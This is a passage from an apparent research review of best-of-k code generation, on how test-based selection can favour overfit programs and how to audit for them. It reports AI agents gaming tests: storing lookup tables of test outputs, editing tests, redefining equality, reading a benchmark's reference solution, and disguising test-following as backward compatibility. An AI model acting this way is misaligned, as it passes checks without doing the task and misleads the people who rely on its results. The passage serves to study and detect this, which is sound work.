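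The comparison also lets only the 7B model benefit from the visible tests, because the 32B model draws a single program at k = 1 and has nothing to select from. When both models draw eight candidates and use the same tests, the 32B model leads by 4.0 points on MBPP+, 7.6 on LiveCodeBench and 4.4 on BigCodeBench, and the two are about level on HumanEval+. Drawing several programs therefore lets a small model catch up with a larger one that draws only one, but the larger model usually stays ahead if it also draws several.

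The case for small models is stronger in IBM's Granite-Code family, where the 3B version with 50 candidates beat a single candidate from the 34B version by 11.1 points on MBPP+, 19.0 on HumanEval+ and 8.5 on LiveCodeBench. But Minitron-8B, made by shrinking a larger model, scored 71.7% on MBPP+ with 50 candidates, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 77.9% with one. Minitron-8B also trailed by 10.0 points on HumanEval+, and the intervals for both deficits exclude zero.

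A weak model can also fall short because it never writes a correct program. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's coverage on LiveCodeBench was 42.9% with 500 candidates, so even a perfect selector could not have matched the Thinking variant of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which solved 51.7% of the problems with a single candidate. Stroebl and colleagues' limit comes from tests that accept wrong programs. Better tests would raise that limit, but they would not have closed this gap. The Qwen3 model is newer and could write much longer answers, so its lead isn't due to size alone.

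A selector that picks the most common behaviour among the accepted programs can also exceed Stroebl and colleagues' limit. Their limit therefore applies to resampling with a given set of tests and the simple selection rule they assume, not to what a weak model can achieve with better selection.

### Reasoning models and newer generators

Reasoning can affect selection more than size does. The Instruct and Thinking variants of Qwen3-30B-A3B have the same number of parameters, but their captured shares on LiveCodeBench are 38 points apart. No two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder differ that much on the same benchmark, at least where the paper reports enough to calculate the share.

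Galanti and colleagues also compared eight candidates from the Instruct variant with a single candidate from the Thinking variant. They used the visible tests with the eight Instruct candidates.

| Benchmark | Instruct, k = 8 | Thinking, k = 1 | Time, Instruct (seconds) | Time, Thinking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 79.3% | 79.5% | 53 | 124 |
| HumanEval+ | 89.9% | 91.2% | 137 | 84 |
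| LiveCodeBench | 53.0% | 51.7% | 199 | 186 |

Accuracy differs by no more than 1.3 points, or about two problems on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. Which method is faster depends on the benchmark. The times are for batches of 40 problems, so they can't be compared between rows.

None of the studies by Galanti and colleagues, Iyengar, and Stroebl and colleagues tested a range of sizes within a family of reasoning models or 2026 frontier models. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested four newer generators on repository-level fixes, but these come from three families, and their captured shares don't rise or fall consistently with pass@1.

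## Checking whether selection prefers programs that only fit the tests

Filtering candidates with tests raises the share of overfit programs among those that remain, but it also raises the share of correct ones. When researchers have examined wrong programs that passed the tests, most seemed to contain ordinary bugs. Special-casing programs, which detect the test inputs or hard-code the expected outputs, are rare on normal tasks, although some models often write them when no correct program can pass the tests.

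### Two programs that pass the same tests

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. The three visible tests have inputs [3, 1, 2], [10, 20, 30, 40] and [5, −1], with expected outputs 2, 30 and −1. Both functions below pass all three tests.

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    answers = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (10, 20, 30, 40): 30, (5, -1): -1}
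    return answers.get(tuple(numbers), 0)
```

The first function sorts the list and returns the second number from the end. It has an ordinary bug. If the largest number appears twice, as in [4, 4, 1], it returns 4 instead of 1. The second is a special-casing program that looks the list up in a table of the three test inputs and returns 0 for anything else. Both are overfit, and a selector that uses only the test results can't distinguish either of them from a correct program.

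Almost any new test list would expose the lookup table, but only one with a repeated maximum would expose the bug. A few ordinary hidden tests will therefore catch most programs that consist only of stored answers, while an ordinary bug can go undetected through hundreds of similar tests. A program that works in general but has a stored answer for one difficult test is also hard to catch.

A generator can hard-code answers to the selector's tests only by luck, unless those tests appeared in its prompt, tool outputs or training data.

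### How filtering changes the mix

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates for one problem. The visible tests accept 20 correct programs and 60 wrong programs. The evaluator then adds ten tests that reject 54 of the 60 wrong ones.

| | Candidates | Share of the pool | Share of accepted programs | Left after ten more tests | Share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 2% | 25% | 20 | 77% |
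| Overfit | 60 | 6% | 75% | 6 | 23% |
| Fails a visible test | 920 | 92% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

Filtering on the visible tests removes the 920 programs that are neither overfit nor correct, which raises the overfit share from 6% to 75% and the correct share from 2% to 25%. Both shares grow by a factor of 12.5, so there are still three overfit programs for every correct one, and picking at random from the accepted programs does not favor overfit ones. The filter's acceptance precision is 25%, which is the limit on selected accuracy for this problem under Iyengar's formula. The ten extra tests raise that limit to 77%.

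As k grows, the expected mix of accepted programs stays the same for a single problem but changes across a benchmark, because the problems still unsolved at large budgets are mostly hard. In the next example, half the problems are easy, with 500 correct programs per 1,000, and half are hard, with one per 1,000. On every problem, the generator also writes five programs per 1,000 that special-case the tests, and the tests reject all other wrong programs.

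| k | Problems with an accepted program | Special-casing share of accepted submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 2% |
| 10 | 53% | 6% |
| 100 | 73% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 42% |

The generator writes special-casing programs at the same rate at every budget. At small budgets, nearly all accepted programs come from the easy half of the problems, where correct programs outnumber special-casing ones by 100 to 1. Hard problems supply half of the submissions at large budgets, and on those problems special-casing programs outnumber correct ones by 5 to 1.

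A selector that submits the program passing the most visible tests can favour programs that only fit those tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine those features. On one task, a C compiler, the Codex agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The search procedure selected the table because it passed more of the visible tests (97%), although it passed none of the hidden ones.

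A partly working program scores badly on a hard task, but a lookup table can still score well. Selected accuracy would not reflect the harm of choosing the lookup table, because it counts both programs as wrong. An evaluator who expects partly working programs should also report the average share of hidden tests that the selected program passes.

### How often accepted programs are wrong

Researchers audit a benchmark by more thoroughly checking programs that passed its tests. In an early audit, Li and colleagues estimated that 62% of the accepted programs for CodeContests were wrong. After they filtered the dataset and generated more tests, the estimate fell to 4%. They also warn about "slow positives", programs that give correct answers but exceed the problem's time or memory limits. In comparing datasets, they note that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the share of accepted programs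 that are wrong, which is consistent with the example above.

EvalPlus, the 2023 project behind HumanEval+ and MBPP+, also created new tests by altering existing ones. This method takes little effort, but an altered input can break the rules of the problem. Brown and colleagues give the example of a test that uses zero where the description specifies a positive integer. Correct programs can handle such an input differently, so the test may reject some of them.

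Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests followed the rules of their problems. They replaced these tests with ones built by language models. One model writes a program that generates inputs, including very large and unusual ones, and another writes a validator that rejects inputs that break the rules. A model also writes a checker for each problem, so that any valid answer counts.

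Wang and colleagues evaluated both sets of tests on 1.72 million contestants' submissions already labelled correct or incorrect. They counted the problems on which the tests correctly classified at least 90% of the correct programs and at least 90% of the incorrect ones. The new dataset had almost twice as many such problems as the original, with about the same number of tests per problem. Even with a quarter as many tests, it had over 80% more of them than the original. *CodeHacker* (2026), a successor, looks for inputs that break particular submissions and evaluates this approach on 2,000 CodeContests+ problems.

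In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, which call for repository-level fixes. They looked for tests on which an accepted patch and the project's own fix behaved differently, then reviewed the differences by hand. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values in two lists, x and y. The original test used data with values missing from both. An accepted patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if their lengths then differed, so it failed when only x had a missing value.

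*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes weak tests that never run the code the patch changed from those that run it but don't check the behaviour that matters. For the second kind, the method generates plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adds tests that reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches.

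*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also generated tests that distinguish accepted patches from the projects' own fixes. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), it found that 7.8% of accepted patches were wrong, averaged over three systems.

| Audit | Accepted programs or patches covered | Share found wrong or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | CodeContests, before more tests and filtering | 62% |
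| Li and colleagues | CodeContests, afterwards | 4% |
| *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* | SWE-bench Verified, three systems | 7.8% |
| *SWE-ABS* | SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, 26 tasks with weak tests | 15.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench Lite, 23 tasks with weak tests | 28.4% |

The last two figures cover only tasks whose tests Yu and colleagues had already found insufficient, so they don't describe all accepted patches. The other rates depend on how thorough each audit was, and a rejected patch can still be a valid alternative.

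These audits examine the tests that benchmarks use for grading. A selector usually has fewer and weaker tests, so the programs it accepts are probably wrong more often. Wrong programs that pass the grading tests can also make the measured selection gap too large or too small.

### What the accepted wrong programs look like

Stroebl and colleagues read ten programs, five each from HumanEval and MBPP, that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. They describe three recurring types of error: faulty logic, missed edge cases such as an empty list, and inefficient loops that are fast enough for the original tests but time out on larger inputs. In an example of faulty logic, a program that should return the positive numbers in a list converts decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

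Special-casing isn't among the recurring types, but ten programs are too few to rule it out. If one in ten accepted wrong programs special-cased the tests, a random sample of ten would contain none about a third of the time.

Some of these failures also reflect an unclear task. In one HumanEval problem, programs failed because they raised an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list. Problem descriptions in these benchmarks often don't specify such cases.

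For repository-level fixes, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examined why accepted patches behaved differently from the original fix. In 46.8% of cases, the two implementations were similar but differed in some detail, and in 27.3%, the generated patch changed more behaviour than the original. Both patterns fit ordinary bugs or valid alternatives better than patches that store the answers the tests expect.

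Accepted wrong programs are also less readable. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to solve HumanEval problems while following style rules for two naming conventions, comments, and the length of lines and functions. Programs that passed only the original tests broke these rules more often than programs that also passed the extended tests, for every model and on all four measures. Problem difficulty may explain part of the difference, since harder problems produce more wrong programs that pass and could also lead to messier code. A selector might still use style to break ties, but Stroebl and colleagues did not test this.

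### Special-casing when the tests are impossible

Special-cased programs are hard to count on normal tasks because someone has to inspect each program. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid this inspection by making the tests contradict the task. In the "one-off" version, they change the expected output of one test. In the "conflicting" version, they add a second test that expects a different result for the same input. The instructions tell the model to follow the task description and not to modify the tests, so any solution that passes must have broken the instructions.

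They applied both changes to 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and tested eight models. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

These rates include four methods: editing the tests, special-casing them, redefining the equality operator so that any comparison succeeds, and counting the calls to a function in order to return different answers to the same input. Editing the tests doesn't work against a selector that runs its own copy, but the other three methods still work. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passing solutions, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the tests.

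The rates also depend heavily on the instructions and on what the model has access to. The rows below give the share of conflicting tasks passed by any of the four methods.

| Change | Tasks and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | LiveCodeBench, o3 | over 85% | 33% |
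| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | SWE-bench, GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty task | SWE-bench, GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and report a faulty task | SWE-bench, o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | SWE-bench, average of models | 33% | 38% |

The strict instructions told the model to stop if it found a flawed test and not to tailor the code to the tests. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced the rate to nearly zero, but it also lowered performance on the normal version of the benchmark. Making the tests read-only restored normal performance and prevented models from editing them, but models could still special-case them.

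Models passed the impossible version of a task more often when the original was easier. Candidate programs may therefore be no more likely to special-case the tests on hard problems, although there would be fewer correct programs to select instead.

These figures show what a model does on impossible tasks, where no correct solution can pass, so they are not estimates for normal tasks. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the experiment.

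Rates on solvable tasks are much lower. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked 2,300 successful attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks by two 2026 models, and an automated judge labelled only 17 (0.7%) as reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade without doing the task, which is broader than special-casing. In three of the 17, for example, the agent made its program exit early to skip the code that crashed.

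Zhao and colleagues also found deliberate exploits to be rare. Far more often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. But Zhao and colleagues cite another benchmark on which further training with reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

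### Whether a larger pool brings more special-casing

A literature search found no study that counts how many selected programs special-case the tests as k grows. The two closest papers are one by Bhandari and colleagues and one by Zhao and colleagues.

Bhandari and colleagues had the generator propose several next actions at each step of a task and a second model choose one. Reward hacking accounted for 4 of 430 successful attempts without selection, 9 of 931 with four proposals per step, and 4 of 939 with eight. The rate showed no clear increase with more proposals, but there were too few cases to rule out a moderate rise. The selector also judged actions by how much progress they seemed to make, without running any tests.

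That rule led to a shortcut at least once. In a task with ambiguous instructions, the selector chose an action to search for the benchmark's public source code, then kept choosing actions that continued the search until the agent had read the reference solution.

Zhao and colleagues tracked the difference between visible and hidden test scores as agents kept revising their code. The typical difference never disappeared, and the largest differences often grew. But each revision builds on earlier code and its test results, so the revisions aren't independent candidates. Most of the difference also comes from features that don't work together.

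The idea that larger pools lead to more special-casing is therefore an inference from the arithmetic of filtering. It mainly assumes that the generator sometimes writes programs that special-case the tests. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that choosing the best of several candidates can return only what the generator produced, so finding a rare exploit depends on how likely the generator is to write it and how many samples are drawn.

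If each of k candidates has probability q of special-casing the tests, the chance that a selector submits such a program is at most kq. When q is 1 in 10,000, this limit is 0.5% for 50 candidates. With 5,000 candidates, 39% of pools would contain at least one such program, and a selector could submit it on problems where nothing else passes.

An evaluator could measure the effect directly by combining repeated sampling with impossible tests. The evaluator changes one expected output in the visible tests, shows all the tests to the generator, and draws a pool of programs for each problem. Since no correct program can pass, a strict filter submits an overfit program whenever the pool contains one that passes. The coverage formula, with c as the number of passing programs, gives the rate of overfit submissions at every k. If each candidate had a 1% chance of passing, the rate would be about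 10% at k = 10 and 63% at k = 100. The evaluator could read the passing programs to distinguish special-casing from misunderstandings that happen to match the false test.

### An audit in four steps

The first step is to hold out tests that neither the generator nor the selector has access to. These tests should check different behaviour from the visible ones, because if near-identical tests are split at random, the held-out tests can miss the same bugs as the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues' method of combining features finds failures that single-feature tests miss.

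The second step is to compare pass rates on the visible and hidden tests for random and selected candidates. The first two rows below use the 1,000-candidate example with its original visible tests. The third row is a made-up result for a selector that breaks ties by average log-probability.

| Program | Passes visible tests | Passes visible and hidden tests | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
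| Random candidate | 8% | 2% | 6 |
| Random accepted candidate | 100% | 25% | 75 |
| Selected candidate | 100% | 15% | 85 |

Comparing only the first and third rows exaggerates how strongly selection favours overfit programs. Choosing an accepted candidate at random, with no preference for overfit programs, already gives a difference of 75 points because the filter has removed all the other candidates. Only the fall from 25% to 15% is due to the tie-break. The evaluator should compare the selected program with a random accepted candidate on problems with at least one accepted candidate, and repeat the comparison at several values of k.

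The third step is to perturb the inputs. In the second-largest-number task, reordering the list shouldn't change the answer. Testing this catches the lookup table but not the function with the ordinary bug. Repeating the largest number shouldn't change the answer either, and testing that catches both programs. For competition problems, *AutoCode* (2025) suggests three kinds of input: every possible small case, large random or extreme values, and inputs designed to make slow programs time out. A validator should confirm that each new input follows the problem's rules.

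A trusted reference solution can supply the expected outputs. Without one, running several candidates on the same input shows where they disagree, though someone must still decide which answer is right.

The fourth step is to read a sample of the programs that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden ones. Signs of special-casing include values copied from the tests, checks for a particular test, call counters and redefined equality operators. If none of 100 randomly chosen programs shows special-casing, the 95% upper limit on the rate of special-casing among such programs is about 3%.

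A language model can help with the reading but shouldn't replace it. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, Claude models detected 86% to 89% of the improper solutions on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. One solution went undetected because the agent described following the false test as backward compatibility, although doing so contradicted the task. Bhandari and colleagues gave their judge the tests, the reference solution, the full record of each attempt and a shell for searching them, which is a better starting point than the program alone.

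### More tests and the correct programs they reject

One possible solution is to use more tests. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025), adding model-written tests consistently improved the accuracy of the selected program, with the largest gains on harder problems and for weaker generators. With one test per problem, tests from Gemma-2-27B were much less useful than those from Llama 3.1 70B, but with 100 they were about equally useful.

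More tests help less if they all miss the same behaviour, as happened with He and colleagues' false problem descriptions. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to those the agents could see, the difference between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. An agent can also store the answers to tests it can see, so tests meant to catch special-casing should be visible to the selector but not to the generator.

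The main drawback of adding tests is that faulty ones reject correct programs. Wang and colleagues found more than 4,000 problems in the original CodeContests whose tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions. Those tests also rejected at least 90% of incorrect submissions, so they would have looked reliable to anyone checking only whether incorrect programs passed.

The problem also affects repository-level fixes. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, *SWE-ABS* inspected all 500 tasks before its main evaluation and found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. Those tests were revised or removed. Without that check, about one task in nine would have had tests that could reject a valid fix because it behaved differently from the reference patch.

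In the 1,000-candidate example, ten sound tests raise acceptance precision from 25% to 77%. But if each new test has a 5% chance of containing an error that makes it reject every correct program, all ten are sound only 60% of the time, and the expected limit on selected accuracy is 46%. If the chance of an error is above about 11% per test, a strict filter does worse with the ten extra tests than without them.

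Running each new test on several independently written correct programs before using it would catch many of these errors, including some that a single reference solution would miss. If no correct programs are available, a selector that doesn't require a program to pass every test, such as CodeT, can tolerate some faulty tests.
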